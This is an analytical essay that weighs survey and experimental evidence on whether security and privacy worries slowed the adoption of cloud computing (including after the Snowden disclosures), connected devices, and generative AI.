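Large firms were both more worried and more likely to use the cloud. *Cloud security remains a barrier for CIOs across Europe* (Saran, 2014) reported from the same survey that, among firms already using the cloud, 57% of large ones named the risk of a breach, against 38% of small and medium-sized ones. 24% of large firms used the public cloud, where many customers share a supplier's machines, compared with 12% of small and medium-sized firms. Firm size can therefore make worry look as though it encourages adoption.

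Information and communication firms used the cloud most, at 45%, followed by professional, scientific and technical firms, at 27%. In all other industries the figure was between 14% and 20%. Those two industries were also the only ones where non-users named security more often than lack of knowledge. A firm probably has to understand the cloud before it can worry about a breach. If so, security concern could rise across an economy simply because more firms are considering the technology, shortly before many of them buy it.

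In an IDC survey of almost 700 European organisations, reported by ITPro, about 43% of full cloud users were concerned about security, compared with 33% of limited users and 39% of non-users. D'Este and colleagues found a similar U shape for concern about the cost of innovation, which was lowest among firms that had only just started innovating. But with 281 full users and 231 non-users in the IDC survey, the four-point gap between them could easily be chance.

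Other worries in the IDC survey differed more clearly between full users and non-users. Full users were more concerned about whether they could audit their supplier (36% against 27%) and about being locked into a contract (33% against 24%), which are problems that customers discover after signing. Non-users were more concerned about where their data would be and about losing control over software upgrades, so these two worries look more like reasons not to use the cloud.

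American figures look very different. In *Digitalization, Cloud Computing, and Innovation in U.S. Businesses* (2022), a working paper from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), only 4.1% of firms said safety or security had adversely affected their adoption or use of the cloud in 2018. Slightly more (6.9%) named cost. More than half (54%) reported no obstacle, and another 30% said the technology was not applicable to their business.

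Much of the contrast comes from the choice of denominator. In the American survey, 96% of firms did not report security as a barrier, but most of them either had no obstacle or had no use for the cloud. Among the remaining 15% or so of the sample, roughly 27% reported security as an obstacle, which is fairly close to Eurostat's 37%. Security can therefore be a leading barrier even though few firms report it. The American survey also took place four years later and included businesses with fewer than ten employees, which Eurostat leaves out.

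European firms meanwhile kept moving to the cloud. The share that paid for cloud services rose from 17.8% in 2014 to 52.7% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cloud computing use surges, adoption triples in a decade* (2026). (Eurostat's original figure for 2014 was 19%. The lower one probably excludes the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU and where 24% of firms used the cloud, according to Out-Law's *Cloud computing "yet to go mainstream"*.) In 2025, 85% of large firms bought cloud services, compared with 52% of small and medium-sized ones, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026). Of the firms that paid for cloud services, 65.5% used them for security software, so many relied on the cloud for protection.

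Cloud use might still have grown faster without security worries. The summer of 2013 was a better test, because those worries rose suddenly while the services stayed the same.

### The Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained user data from American internet companies. The disclosures made it much more credible that the US government would read data held by American suppliers, but they did not make the suppliers' services slower or more expensive. Worried customers could also change supplier without giving up the cloud. These are fairly good conditions for testing whether worry changes what people buy.

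Early customer surveys suggested a large effect. In *PRISM's fallout*, Collier cited a survey in which more than half of people outside the United States said they were less likely to use American cloud services. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 10% of foreign respondents said they had already cancelled a project with an American supplier.

Daniel Castro, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, used such answers to make a forecast. In *The Economic Cost of PRISM on the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry* (2013), he estimated that American cloud suppliers would lose $22 billion to $35 billion by 2016. He assumed that they would lose 10 to 20 percent of the foreign market, based partly on the cancelled projects. Those cancellations are weak evidence for the assumption, because a company that cancels one project may keep five others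 with the same supplier, and it may revive the cancelled one a year later.

James Staten, an analyst at Forrester, thought the losses could be far larger. In *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, he started from ITIF's $35 billion and added about $10 billion for American companies that would avoid American suppliers in their business abroad. He then assumed that other governments' spying would hurt non-American cloud suppliers just as much, which added another $35 billion. Adding hosting and outsourcing outside the cloud, a market three times as large, brought the total to about $180 billion, or a quarter of revenue from IT services.

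Staten himself called the $180 billion figure "scary" but "probably unrealistic," a caveat that people who quote it often leave out. He expected most companies to stay because the services were worth the risk of surveillance and leaving would often be too expensive or complicated. He advised them to encrypt their data instead.

Two years later, Forrester surveyed the customers. *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates* (Ferrara, 2015) estimated that American suppliers would lose just over $500 million in revenue from cloud services and platforms between 2014 and 2016. Including outsourcing, the estimated loss was $47 billion over three years, most of it borne by traditional outsourcers. According to Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact*, fewer than a third of non-American companies had moved data away from American partners, while more than 90% of those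 surveyed said the leak had increased the use of encryption.

In ITIF's *Beyond the USA Freedom Act*, Castro and McQuinn (2015) argued instead that the damage had spread from cloud suppliers to the whole American technology industry and would probably "far exceed" $35 billion. They gave no new total. The table compares the estimates.

| Estimate | Whose losses | Spending covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
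| ITIF, 2013 | American suppliers | Foreign cloud market | $22–35 billion by 2016 |
| Staten, 2013 | American and other suppliers | Cloud, hosting and outsourcing | Up to $180 billion by 2016 |
| Forrester, 2015 | American suppliers | Cloud only, customers abroad | Just over $0.5 billion, 2014–2016 |
| Forrester, 2015 | American suppliers | Cloud and outsourcing, customers abroad | $47 billion over three years |
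| Castro and McQuinn, 2015 | American technology industry | All sales | More than $35 billion, no total given |

Only the first and third rows are similar enough to compare. Both cover the cloud business that American suppliers would lose because foreign customers were worried, and Forrester's figure is about 2% of the low end of ITIF's forecast. The $47 billion is higher than ITIF's forecast but doesn't confirm it, because nearly all of it comes from outsourcing, which ITIF did not count. It also can't be used to test Staten's $180 billion, because most of that loss would have fallen on suppliers outside the United States.

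Forrester's figures are estimates too. It published them in mid-2015, so they include a forecast for the following year and a half, and they rely on customers' explanations for spending less. Forrester also advises the companies whose losses it was estimating. Even so, the actual losses would have to be more than forty times Forrester's estimate to reach the bottom of ITIF's range.

Castro and McQuinn give many examples of lost business. A large German insurer dropped a plan to use the American cloud company Salesforce. Foreign customers fell from 60% of the web hosting company Servint's business to nearly 30%. The German government stopped using Verizon for internet service in several departments, and Boeing lost a contract for Brazilian fighter jets. Cisco, which makes network equipment, had 60 products on China's list for government purchases in 2012 and none in 2014.

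These cases are good evidence that the disclosures had some effect. But a list of customers who left doesn't show how many stayed, and some of the losses had other causes. Castro and McQuinn themselves argue that governments used anger over surveillance as an excuse to protect their own industries. China already had commercial reasons to prefer Chinese equipment before PRISM became public. ITIF was also campaigning for surveillance reform, and large losses strengthened its case.

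Several of the firmest refusals came from governments, which had the most to fear from American intelligence and could accept a more expensive supplier without losing customers. Some then restricted what private companies could do. Castro and McQuinn mention a 2014 Russian policy that required internet companies to set up data centres in the country. Security worries can therefore lead to laws that limit a technology's use, even where worried companies would have kept using it.

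In one case, stated intentions matched later behaviour fairly well. Castro and McQuinn cite a 2014 survey in which 25% of businesses in the United Kingdom and Canada planned to pull company data out of the United States, and Forrester later found that a little under a third of non-American companies had moved data. The samples differ, so the match may be partly luck. But the survey question was about a specific action, kind of data and country, and psychologists have found that such specific questions predict behaviour best. The share of companies that moved data would still have been a poor guide to the share of revenue that suppliers would lose, because a company can move its personnel files to Frankfurt and leave everything else where it was.

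### Encryption instead of leaving

Staten's advice in 2013 was to "bring your own encryption". The customer encrypts its data before sending it to the supplier and keeps the key. A government that demands the data from the supplier then gets a file it cannot read, and has to ask the customer for the key. This addresses what worried companies about PRISM, that a government could go to their supplier without their knowledge. It is also usually much cheaper than moving to a new supplier and retraining staff.

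Encryption works well for storage, but most software has to decrypt data before processing them, so a company that wants its supplier to process its accounts usually can't keep them unreadable to that supplier. If the supplier holds the key, encryption also gives no protection when the supplier is ordered to hand over the data. Forrester's figure of more than 90% includes companies that increased their encryption in any way, and many of them may have chosen a form that would not have stopped the NSA.

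If more than 90% of companies encrypted more and nearly a third moved data, at least a fifth must have done both. For them, encryption was an extra precaution, not a substitute for leaving. The other companies that encrypted more did so instead of moving their data.

*NSA revelations impact on the Cloud* (Alsop, 2014) reports a survey of 1,000 IT decision-makers in five countries by the Japanese telecommunications company NTT Communications. Almost nine in ten said they were changing how they bought cloud services because of Snowden. NTT was selling cloud services as an alternative to American ones, so it had an interest in this result. The figure could still be right, because it is close to Forrester's figure for encryption and "changing how they buy" covers everything from cancelling a contract to adding a clause to it.

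### German companies before and after

Germany has the most detailed figures on what individual companies did. Bitkom, the German IT industry association, and the consultancy KPMG have surveyed companies with at least 20 employees about cloud computing every year since 2011. For KPMG's *Cloud-Monitor 2014* (2014), interviewers telephoned 403 managers in November and December 2013, about half a year after the first disclosures.

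Attitudes had worsened. Some 49% of companies said the surveillance debate had made them more negative about the public cloud, and 61% of cloud users trusted their suppliers less. In addition, 44% had become more negative about the private cloud, which serves a single company and often runs in its own building. KPMG points out that an internal private cloud is as safe as a company's other internal systems, so part of the reaction was a general unease only loosely related to the actual risk.

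Fewer companies acted on it. Managers could give several answers to the question of what they had done:

| Reaction | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Demanded more security from IT and telecoms suppliers | 31% |
| Would use no cloud services for the next twelve months | 23% |
| Postponed cloud projects they had already planned | 13% |
| Gave up existing cloud projects or services | 11% |
| Nothing for the time being | 49% |

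Eighteen percent had postponed a project, given one up or done both, which is too many to fit the claim that companies ignore their own worries. Yet the share of companies using the cloud rose from 37% to 40% in the same year. If the 11% had all left the cloud completely, another 14% of companies would have had to start using it to produce that rise. More likely, many of the 11% dropped one project and kept others.

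The 23% who ruled out using the cloud in 2014 are also weaker evidence than they seem. According to Kempf (2014), then Bitkom's president, 31% of companies were not discussing the cloud at all. A company with no plans to use it could say it was staying away for security reasons without changing what it did.

Customers also became more particular about their suppliers. Three quarters of the companies that used or were considering the cloud now insisted that a supplier have its headquarters and data centres in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. Far fewer had cared about the headquarters a year earlier. When KPMG asked about a national cloud that would keep all data inside Germany, 62% of companies were in favour, but only 25% would have wanted it if it cost more, and only 12% of the largest companies. The concern about where data is kept has lasted, and KPMG's *Cloud Monitor 2025* (2025) is subtitled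 "Digital sovereignty begins in the cloud".

Kempf concluded that events like the NSA affair could slow the move to the cloud but not stop it. This can be checked against later rounds of the survey. The figures below come from Kempf for the first two years and from Bitkom (2017) for the other three.

| Year | Companies using any cloud | Companies using the public cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 37% | 10% |
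| 2013 | 40% | 15% |
| 2014 | 44% | 16% |
| 2015 | 54% | 26% |
| 2016 | 65% | 29% |

Public cloud use barely grew in 2014, the first full year after the disclosures, then rose by ten points in 2015, as we would expect if companies had postponed adopting it. If use had kept growing by five points a year after 2013, it would have reached 25% in 2015, and it actually reached 26%. So if the scandal did delay German companies, they had caught up about two years after it broke.

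But with around 400 companies in a typical round, each of these figures could be off by three or four points, and the pause in 2014 may just reflect an unlucky sample. KPMG's *Cloud-Monitor 2015* (2015) reports that security was still the largest obstacle to using the cloud, or using it more, in 2014. Cloud use then grew faster in 2015 than in any other year of the series, so a forecast based on security's rank would have been badly wrong.

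Adoption figures also don't show how selectively companies used the cloud. In 2016, according to Bitkom, 84% of companies kept business information they considered uncritical in the public cloud, but only 27% of public cloud users kept personal data there and 19% kept critical business information. Nine in ten cloud users had special security services such as encryption or monitoring. Companies that Eurostat would have counted as ordinary adopters were keeping the data they most feared to lose out of the public cloud. Some may have had no reason to move those data, but the pattern is what one would expect if worry limited what companies put in the cloud more than it stopped them from using it.

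Bitkom also found that only about a third of companies involved their security department early when choosing a supplier. In the rest, the staff best placed to raise security concerns had little chance to influence the decision until others had largely made it.

### Was there still a delay?

Eurostat's 2014 survey puts an upper limit of about ten years on how long security worries delayed cloud adoption in the EU. In that survey, 37% of non-users, or about 30% of all firms, named security as an obstacle. If all of them would otherwise have bought cloud services, use would have been 49% instead of 19%. The EU did not reach 49% until about 2024, judging by the 45.3% that Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026) gives for 2023. A ten-year delay is not credible, because firms could name several obstacles and many would have stayed out anyway for lack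 of knowledge or money. The survey is equally consistent with no delay at all.

Cloud use varied enough between countries that security worries could have had some effect. In 2014, 51% of Finnish firms used the cloud, compared with fewer than 10% in Hungary, Bulgaria, Greece, Poland, Latvia and Romania. In 2025, Finland was still first, at 79.2%, and Bulgaria had only just reached 17.8%, the EU average for 2014.

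Finnish enterprises that did not use the cloud reported less worry about security. According to Statistics Finland's *One-half of enterprises use cloud services* (2014), 28% of them named data security as a concern, against 37% in the EU as a whole. Lack of knowledge was equally common in Finland and the EU, at 42%. This fits the idea that worry holds countries back, but it is a single comparison, and Finland differs from Bulgaria in income, digital skills and much else. A proper test would need answers to the same question from every country and a measure of worry from before the gap in cloud use opened.

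Infrastructure alone can produce such differences. NCSES compared American firms of the same size and industry and found that those in the largest cities were about 45% more likely to use the cloud than those in the most remote rural counties. It suspects that slow internet connections explain the gap, though its data could not confirm this. Researchers who left out broadband might easily attribute the gap to rural firms' caution.

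The evidence is mixed on whether regulated industries, where a breach can bring a fine as well as embarrassment, held back most. In KPMG's survey, sceptics outnumbered supporters of the cloud among German chemical and pharmaceutical companies but not among financial companies, although with only about 50 companies per industry neither result is very firm. In Finland, 23% of non-users named legal uncertainty as an obstacle, so the law did discourage some firms. In the American survey, only 1% named laws and regulations. Where a rule forbids a bank to send customer records abroad, the bank's own worry has little effect on the outcome.

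Researchers have also used regressions, which estimate how strongly each of several factors is related to adoption while holding the others constant. *Understanding the determinants of cloud computing adoption* applied this method to 111 high-technology firms in Taiwan. Firms were more likely to have adopted cloud computing if they saw an advantage in it, had support from top management, were large, or felt pressure from competitors and trading partners. Security was not among the eight factors studied, so the results can't show whether security worries slowed adoption.

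*Relationship Between Specific Security Concerns and CIO Intention* tested security using answers from 261 technology executives in the United States. Three specific security concerns predicted whether the executives intended to adopt the cloud. But the study measured concerns and intentions at the same time and did not track what the executives later bought. The fit was also suspiciously close, with the concerns accounting for well over half of the variation that such a model could explain, far more than attitudes usually explain in behaviour. An executive who has already decided against the cloud will probably describe it as insecure on a questionnaire, in which case the answers about concern and intention measure much the same opinion.

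## Did security and privacy worries slow the spread of connected devices?

Mostly companies decided whether to adopt cloud computing, but both companies and households buy connected devices. These devices, known together as the internet of things (IoT), are everyday objects and machines that connect to the internet, such as doorbells, watches, electricity meters and factory sensors. Some people worry that hackers might watch a family through its camera or stop a production line. Others worry about what manufacturers do with the data the devices collect.

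### Companies

The most detailed figures on companies come from Microsoft, which sells IoT software and cloud services. For its *IoT Signals* (2019), a research agency surveyed 3,233 managers, IT staff and developers at companies with at least 1,000 employees in six countries. Some 85% worked at companies that were adopting IoT, and 97% of these adopters had security concerns. *IoT Signals* (2021) reports that adoption was 91% in 2020 and 90% in 2021, and that 91% of organisations had security concerns in 2021.

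In 2019 Microsoft wrote that these concerns were "not hindering adoption", but its figures can't show that, because it reports the level of concern only for adopters, not for the 488 non-adopters in its sample. Even if it reported both, only 90 of the 2,745 adopters were unworried, which is very few to compare with the rest. Comparing countries doesn't help either, because concern among adopters ranged only from 95% in Germany to 99% in China. Such a small difference can hardly explain why adoption was 73% in the UK and 88% in both Germany and China.

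Nearly all respondents reported a concern, partly because routine maintenance counted as one. The concerns they could name included updating software and changing default passwords, which a competent IT department would do even if it wasn't worried.

Microsoft's method of choosing respondents also raised the reported adoption rate. The researchers screened 10,365 people at large companies and ruled out about 42% for knowing too little about IoT or having no say in decisions about it. If everyone they ruled out worked at companies without IoT, the adoption rate would have been about 49% instead of 85%. The true figure is probably well above 49%, since plenty of people with no say work at companies that use IoT. But the survey may have missed companies that rejected IoT years ago over its risks, because they may have nobody left who makes decisions about it.

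The survey also defined "adoption" broadly, counting companies that were still learning about IoT or running a trial. Only 74% of respondents had at least one project in use. Worries that kept projects in the trial stage would therefore not have lowered the headline adoption figure.

The closest thing to a test in the 2019 survey is a comparison between adopters in general and the 7% who called security a top challenge. Of that 7%, 73% planned to use IoT more within two years, against 75% of adopters in general. The 75% excludes adopters with no plans to use IoT at all in that period, while the 73% includes them. Calculated the same way, the two rates are practically equal, so there is no sign that the most worried adopters were holding back. But there were only 203 of them, too few to rule out a real difference of five or six points, and the survey figures show plans to expand, not actual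 expansion. The group also excludes any company that stayed out of IoT because of security.

Companies that tried IoT and gave it up would be more informative. In 2021, 7% of respondents worked at companies that had stopped using IoT, while only 2% worked at companies that had never used it. Microsoft doesn't report why the 7% stopped. It lists 13 reasons why trials failed, but security isn't one of them, so a trial stopped by the security team would have been recorded under another reason.

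The 2021 survey suggests that worry limited how far some companies went. When asked what kept them from using IoT more, 29% said the security risk wasn't worth it, one point behind the most common answer, that they were still implementing their current projects. In 2019, 19% had named security, but the 2021 survey used a different list of answers and covered five more countries, so the increase may not be real. Also in 2021, 66% of companies planned to use IoT more. The worried 29% could all be among the companies with no such plans, or most of them could be expanding anyway. Microsoft didn't publish a table showing how the two groups overlap.

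Other companies went ahead and added safeguards. An information security director at a manufacturer told the 2019 researchers that connected devices were a big weakness, but that the benefits outweighed the risk and his company took extra precautions. In 2021, 43% of adopters designed their security assuming that any part of a project could be breached, 42% monitored data flows for breaches, and 32% hired or assigned people to try to break in. Each safeguard was used by fewer than half of the companies, although 91% were worried.

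### Whether households bought a device at all

In March 2019 the polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed at least 1,000 people online in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, the UK, France, Australia and Japan) for two non-profit groups, Consumers International and the Internet Society. *The trust opportunity*, the groups' report on the survey, states that 63% of people found connected devices "creepy" in the way they collect data. Yet 69% owned at least one, such as a games console, a fitness monitor or a voice assistant.

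Among people who owned no connected device, 28% gave distrust of privacy or security as a reason for not buying one. The same share said the devices were too expensive, and 63% said they had no need for them. Non-owners made up 31% of everyone surveyed, so distrust could have kept at most about 9% of people (28% of 31%) from owning any connected device. If all of them had bought one, ownership would have been 78% instead of 69%.

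The real effect was probably smaller. The 28% covers only non-owners who did not intend to buy, and we can't tell from the groups how many non-owners that was. If it was half of all non-owners, the 9% falls to about 4%. People could also give several reasons, and someone who distrusts smart speakers and has no use for one would not have bought one even if they had trusted it.

But the 9% leaves out people who own one connected device and refuse another because of security or privacy worries. A man who has a games console but won't buy a voice assistant because it might record him counts as an owner.

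Consumers International and the Internet Society caution that they asked about risk and concern directly, so they can't tell how much people think about these things unprompted. This applies most to the 63%, who agreed with a ready-made statement that the devices are creepy. The interviewers asked for reasons for not buying before they asked about creepiness or data, so those questions can't have inflated the 28%. But distrust was one of only five substantive answers offered, and some people may have chosen it only because it was listed.

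Comparing the six countries gives weak evidence that worry didn't keep ownership down. Japan had the smallest shares of respondents who found the devices creepy (46%) and who were concerned about how they collect data (52%), but 46% of Japanese respondents owned no device, compared with an average of 31%. The evidence is weak because Japan differs from the other countries in many ways.

In the EU, 70% of people aged 16 to 74 used at least one connected device in 2024, according to Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025). National figures ranged from 46% in Poland to 95% in the Netherlands. Across the EU, 58% used an internet-connected TV, 30% a watch or other wearable, 19% a smart speaker or audio system, and only 12% a connected alarm, camera or other home security device. The most common reason for not using connected devices was lack of need (41%), followed by cost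 (9%), privacy (8%) and security (7%). The shares citing lack of need or cost had hardly changed since 2020, when they were 43% and 11%, based on the 2022 figures and changes reported in EU Reporter.

Eurostat's "non-users" may still use some connected devices. The *ICT HH IND 2024 Model Questionnaire*, published by Ireland's Central Statistics Office, begins with questions about smart-home devices and voice assistants. Only people who use none of these are asked for their reasons, and the questions about TVs, consoles and watches come later. Someone who watches Netflix on a smart TV every evening may therefore be counted as a non-user, and someone who has a smart thermostat but refuses a voice assistant is not asked why.

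Spain looks quite different from the EU average. INE, the Spanish statistics office, found that 54.6% of internet users had none of these smart-home devices or assistants. Of all internet users, including those who had devices, 34.3% said they had no need for them, but 22.6% named privacy and 21.9% named hacking, both ahead of cost at 15.8%.

| Survey | What people did without | No need | Cost | Privacy or security |
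|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six countries, 2019 | Any connected device | Up to 20% | Up to 9% | Up to 9% |
| EU, 2024 | Smart-home devices and assistants | Up to 41% | Up to 9% | Up to 8% (privacy), 7% (security) |
| Spain | Smart-home devices and assistants | 34% | 16% | 23% (privacy), 22% (hacking) |

The EU figures are upper limits on the shares of all adults, because Eurostat describes them as shares of people who had never used the devices. Spain's figures would be easier to reconcile with the others if Eurostat's were in fact shares of all adults, but even then Spaniards named privacy almost three times as often as people in the EU as a whole. If privacy was the deciding reason for all of the 22.6% who named it, it accounted for about two fifths of Spanish non-use. That share is too large for a forecaster to ignore, though lack of need was again the most common reason.

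Spanish households nevertheless kept buying connected devices. In what appears to be an earlier round of the survey, INE found that 58.6% of internet users had none of the devices, and fewer people gave privacy (20.8%) or hacking (18.9%) as a reason. The number of people without devices then fell, while these worries became more common reasons for not having them. This may be partly because people who once hadn't thought about smart speakers had since heard enough about them to object.

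### Which device people bought

A worried household might buy a safer camera rather than go without one. In the six-country survey, 77% of people said that information about a device's privacy and security was important to their decision to buy. Researchers have also tested this in studies involving money.

Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, recruited 180 Americans in 2021 for what they described as market research on a new $60 smart speaker or smoke detector. Participants chose between discount coupons for two versions of it. For example, one choice was between $35 off a speaker that would never receive security updates and $20 off the same speaker with automatic updates. Anyone who took the second coupon was giving up $15 for the updates. The researchers said they would pick one of these choices at random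 and honour it, so participants had a reason to answer truthfully. (The product did not exist. The researchers explained this afterwards and paid everyone $10.)

The first 130 participants judged one improvement at a time. All the improvements below made the device seem less risky, but people were willing to pay for only some of them.

| Safer version | Compared with | Extra amount people would pay |
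|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage without the user's identity | Storage linked to the user | $13 |
| Automatic security updates | No updates | $12 |
| Automatic security updates | Manual updates | $6 |
| Password plus a second login step | Password only | None detectable |
| No cloud storage | Storage without the user's identity | $8 less |

Twelve dollars is a fifth of the price, a lot for a feature that most shops barely mention. But people would pay for safety only if it didn't make the device less convenient. They agreed that a second login step was safer but found it a nuisance, and they preferred devices with cloud storage although they thought them riskier. Asking people how risky a device seems would have predicted their choices well in the first two rows and badly in the last two.

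The other 50 participants saw labels that combined five features. Compared with a speaker that had no security information, they would pay about $34 more for one with the most protective label and about $23 less for one whose label showed poor practices. Some assumed that an unlabelled device was much like others on the market. A manufacturer with poor security therefore does better by not disclosing it, and worried customers have no way to avoid its products.

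Emami-Naeini and colleagues accepted only people who were already interested in buying connected devices, so they excluded anyone whom worry had put off these devices altogether. The experiment also drew people's attention to security as they chose a device, which shops seldom do. It shows that worry can change which device people buy, but not how often this happens.

Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2024), in *IoT Market Dynamics*, obtained sales figures from a large Dutch online shop for January 2019 to August 2023. They matched 385 cameras, printers, speakers and watches with security and privacy ratings from the Dutch consumer association's tests. The ratings had almost no correlation with sales (0.05). The four best-selling speakers, which made up about 56% of speaker sales in the sample, had below-average ratings and above-average prices.

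However, when the researchers held price, overall quality, customer ratings and the number of reviews constant, a device rated 1.5 points higher for security and privacy on a ten-point scale had 56% higher sales. This relationship weakened as prices rose. One possible explanation is that buyers do reward security, but other differences between products hide this in the raw figures.

There are reasons to doubt that reading, and Vetrivel and colleagues don't claim that better security caused the higher sales. Customers' ratings were unrelated to the experts' security ratings, so most buyers probably couldn't tell which devices were safe. Careful manufacturers may also be better at marketing or have better-known brands. The model also holds the number of reviews constant, which is odd because people mostly write reviews after buying. In the Dutch shop, the number of reviews had a correlation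 of 0.80 with sales, so the model compares devices that had already sold in similar numbers, and the 56% is hard to interpret.

Buyers also had little information about how long devices would receive updates. Dutch online shops agreed in 2020 to show this, but three years later only 4.3% of products sold on both sites had complete information on each. Devices with complete information at the Dutch shop had 69% higher sales, other things being equal, though again the information may not be the cause.

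### How owners set their devices up

Many households began to worry about privacy and security too late to affect the purchase. *Exploring How Privacy and Security Factor into IoT Device Purchase Behavior* (Emami-Naeini, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 24 people about devices they had bought. Most hadn't considered privacy or security beforehand and became concerned later, after reading news reports, talking to friends or seeing the device do something unexpected. For them privacy was a revealed barrier, meaning one they encountered only after adoption, though it could still affect how they used the device or whether they bought another.

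Many worried people don't know how to act on their concern. In the six-country survey, 80% knew how to set and reset a password, but only 50% knew that they could stop a device from collecting data about them. Since 65% were concerned about how connected devices collect and use data, at least 15% of respondents were concerned but didn't know about the setting most relevant to their concern. The survey has no data on how many of those who knew about the setting had changed it, so it can't show whether worried owners set up their devices more cautiously than unworried ones.

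Worry can also make a device less safe. In the coupon experiment, 32% of participants preferred manual updates to automatic ones, often because they wanted control or distrusted the companies sending the updates. An owner who turns off automatic updates and then forgets to install them by hand leaves known security holes open.

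## Do people who worry about AI use it less?

Trying an AI chatbot is usually free and takes a minute, so it is a much smaller commitment than buying a connected camera. People can also ask a chatbot for recipes without asking it medical questions. Worry may therefore affect how often people use AI, and for what, even if it stops few of them from trying it.

Many surveys can't show whether worried people use AI less, because nearly everyone who answers is both worried and a user. AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia*, surveyed 330 Saudis and found widespread concern about privacy, misinformation and misuse. Yet 93% used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), which left 24 non-users, too few for a useful comparison. The researchers also shared the survey link openly, so people interested in AI were probably more likely to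 answer. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) covered only ChatGPT users, most of whom used it at least weekly. On average, they worried about the privacy of their conversations and didn't expect them to stay private. They used ChatGPT despite these worries, but might have used it more without them.

### A British survey of worry and use

*Women Worry, Men Adopt* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) uses a larger and more representative sample, from a UK government survey of attitudes to data and AI. The survey covered 4,225 adults in 2023 and another 4,947 in 2024. In 2024, 20.4% of men and 14.7% of women used generative AI at least once a week for personal purposes. Stephany and Duszynski investigated whether this gap arose partly because women took AI's risks to society more seriously.

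Each person's worry score is the share of four possible AI risks (to mental health, the climate, data privacy and jobs) that they named, so someone who named two scored 0.5. The average score was about 0.20, or fewer than one risk per person.

Stephany and Duszynski then compared this score with other predictors of weekly personal use, including digital literacy, education and occupation. They used random forests, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions. They built separate models for men and women in three age groups. Among women, worry was the first or second most useful predictor in every age group. Among men, it ranked first for those aged 36 to 50, second for those over 50 and fifth for those aged 18 to 35.

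The models were not very accurate. Given one person who used AI weekly and one who didn't, they would have picked out the weekly user 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. More importantly, worry's rank as a predictor doesn't show whether worried people used AI more or less.

Stephany and Duszynski also examined whether people who became more optimistic about AI started using it more. The survey had not questioned anyone twice, so they paired people from 2023 with people from 2024 who had the same gender and a similar age, education and occupation. In some pairs, the 2024 member was more optimistic about AI's effect on society. Among women aged 18 to 35, the 2024 member used AI more than the 2023 member in 34% of those pairs and 14% of the others. The figures for young men were 38% and 22%, a difference that could be due to chance.

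But each pair consists of two different people, so we don't know whether anyone's views or use of AI changed. Suppose the 2023 member is a female shop assistant who dislikes AI and never uses it, and the 2024 member is another of the same age who likes it and uses it daily. The pair counts as a rise in both optimism and use, even though each woman's views may have stayed the same for years. The matching therefore mostly repeats the simpler finding that optimistic people use AI more.

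Stephany and Duszynski made much stronger claims in the abstract of their first version, from January 2026. They wrote that women used AI less "because they perceive its societal risks differently", and that greater optimism raised young women's use from 13% to 33%. In the revised version, they say that the matching does not identify causal effects and describe the results as associations, which is all their data can support.

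### Which worries go with less use

The revised version has an appendix table of weekly personal use in 2024 among people with various worries. We can use it to check whether worried people use AI less at all, a more basic question than the one about women and men. The last column below is calculated from the published rates and group sizes. It is approximate because the survey weighted some respondents more than others.

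| Group | People | Weekly users | Weekly users among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 4,927 | 17.5% | |
| Named climate as a risk of AI | 426 | 23.1% | 17.0% |
| Named mental health | 490 | 22.2% | 17.0% |
| Saw AI as a big risk to society | 232 | 17.9% | 17.5% |
| Named data privacy | 1,205 | 16.4% | 17.8% |
| Named job losses | 1,864 | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| Named loss of human agency | 1,400 | 13.2% | 19.2% |
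| Optimistic about AI | 1,944 | 31.3% | 8.5% |
| Could explain AI in detail | 761 | 38.5% | 13.7% |

People who worried about jobs used AI less than everyone else, by about four percentage points, and those who worried about humans losing control over decisions used it less by about six points. People who worried about the climate used it more, by about six points, as did those who worried about mental health, by about five. The difference for people who worried about privacy is small enough to be chance. Those who saw AI as a big risk to society used it about as much as everyone else, but there were only 232 of them, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 23%.

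So whether worried people use AI less depends on what they worry about, and a general question about concern would mix people who use AI more than average with people who use it less. The worry score also mixes them. Someone who named only climate and someone who named only jobs would both score 0.25, although weekly use differed by eight points between people with these two worries.

The table also casts doubt on the idea that worry about mental health put women off AI. The gap between men and women was 19 points among people with this worry, compared with 6 points in the whole sample, but nearly all of the increase came from men. Of the men who worried about mental health, 33% used AI weekly, compared with 20% of all men. The figures for women were 14% and 15%. The idea that worry put women off fits privacy better. Women who named privacy as a worry used AI less than women in general (12%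 against 15%), while men who named it used AI about as much as other men.

Stephany and Duszynski also report a gap between men and women among people who worried about mental health and knew a lot about AI. The gap is 45.7 points in the main text and 48.9 in the appendix. It was the largest among many combinations of characteristics, some of which covered little more than 50 people, so its size is likely to be partly luck.

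Optimism separated users from non-users much better than any worry did. Optimists were almost four times as likely as everyone else to use AI weekly. The table doesn't make clear whether they were optimistic about AI's effect on society or on themselves, because it gives identical figures for both, and one row is probably a copying mistake. If the figures are for personal optimism, they partly measure how useful people expect AI to be, or have already found it.

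People can also be both optimistic and worried about AI. A teacher may expect AI to save her hours of marking and still think it will harm the climate. A survey that covers only risks will miss her main reason for using it.

### How knowledge could raise both worry and use

People who worry about AI's effect on the climate use it more. This may be because people who know a lot about AI have more uses for it and are also more likely to have heard how much electricity it needs.

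Suppose weekly AI use depended only on whether people could explain AI in detail, not on worry about the climate. Based on the survey figures, 23.1% of the climate-worried would still use AI weekly if about 38% of them could explain it in detail. Among all respondents, 15% could. That is a large difference in knowledge, but a smaller one would still account for part of the gap.

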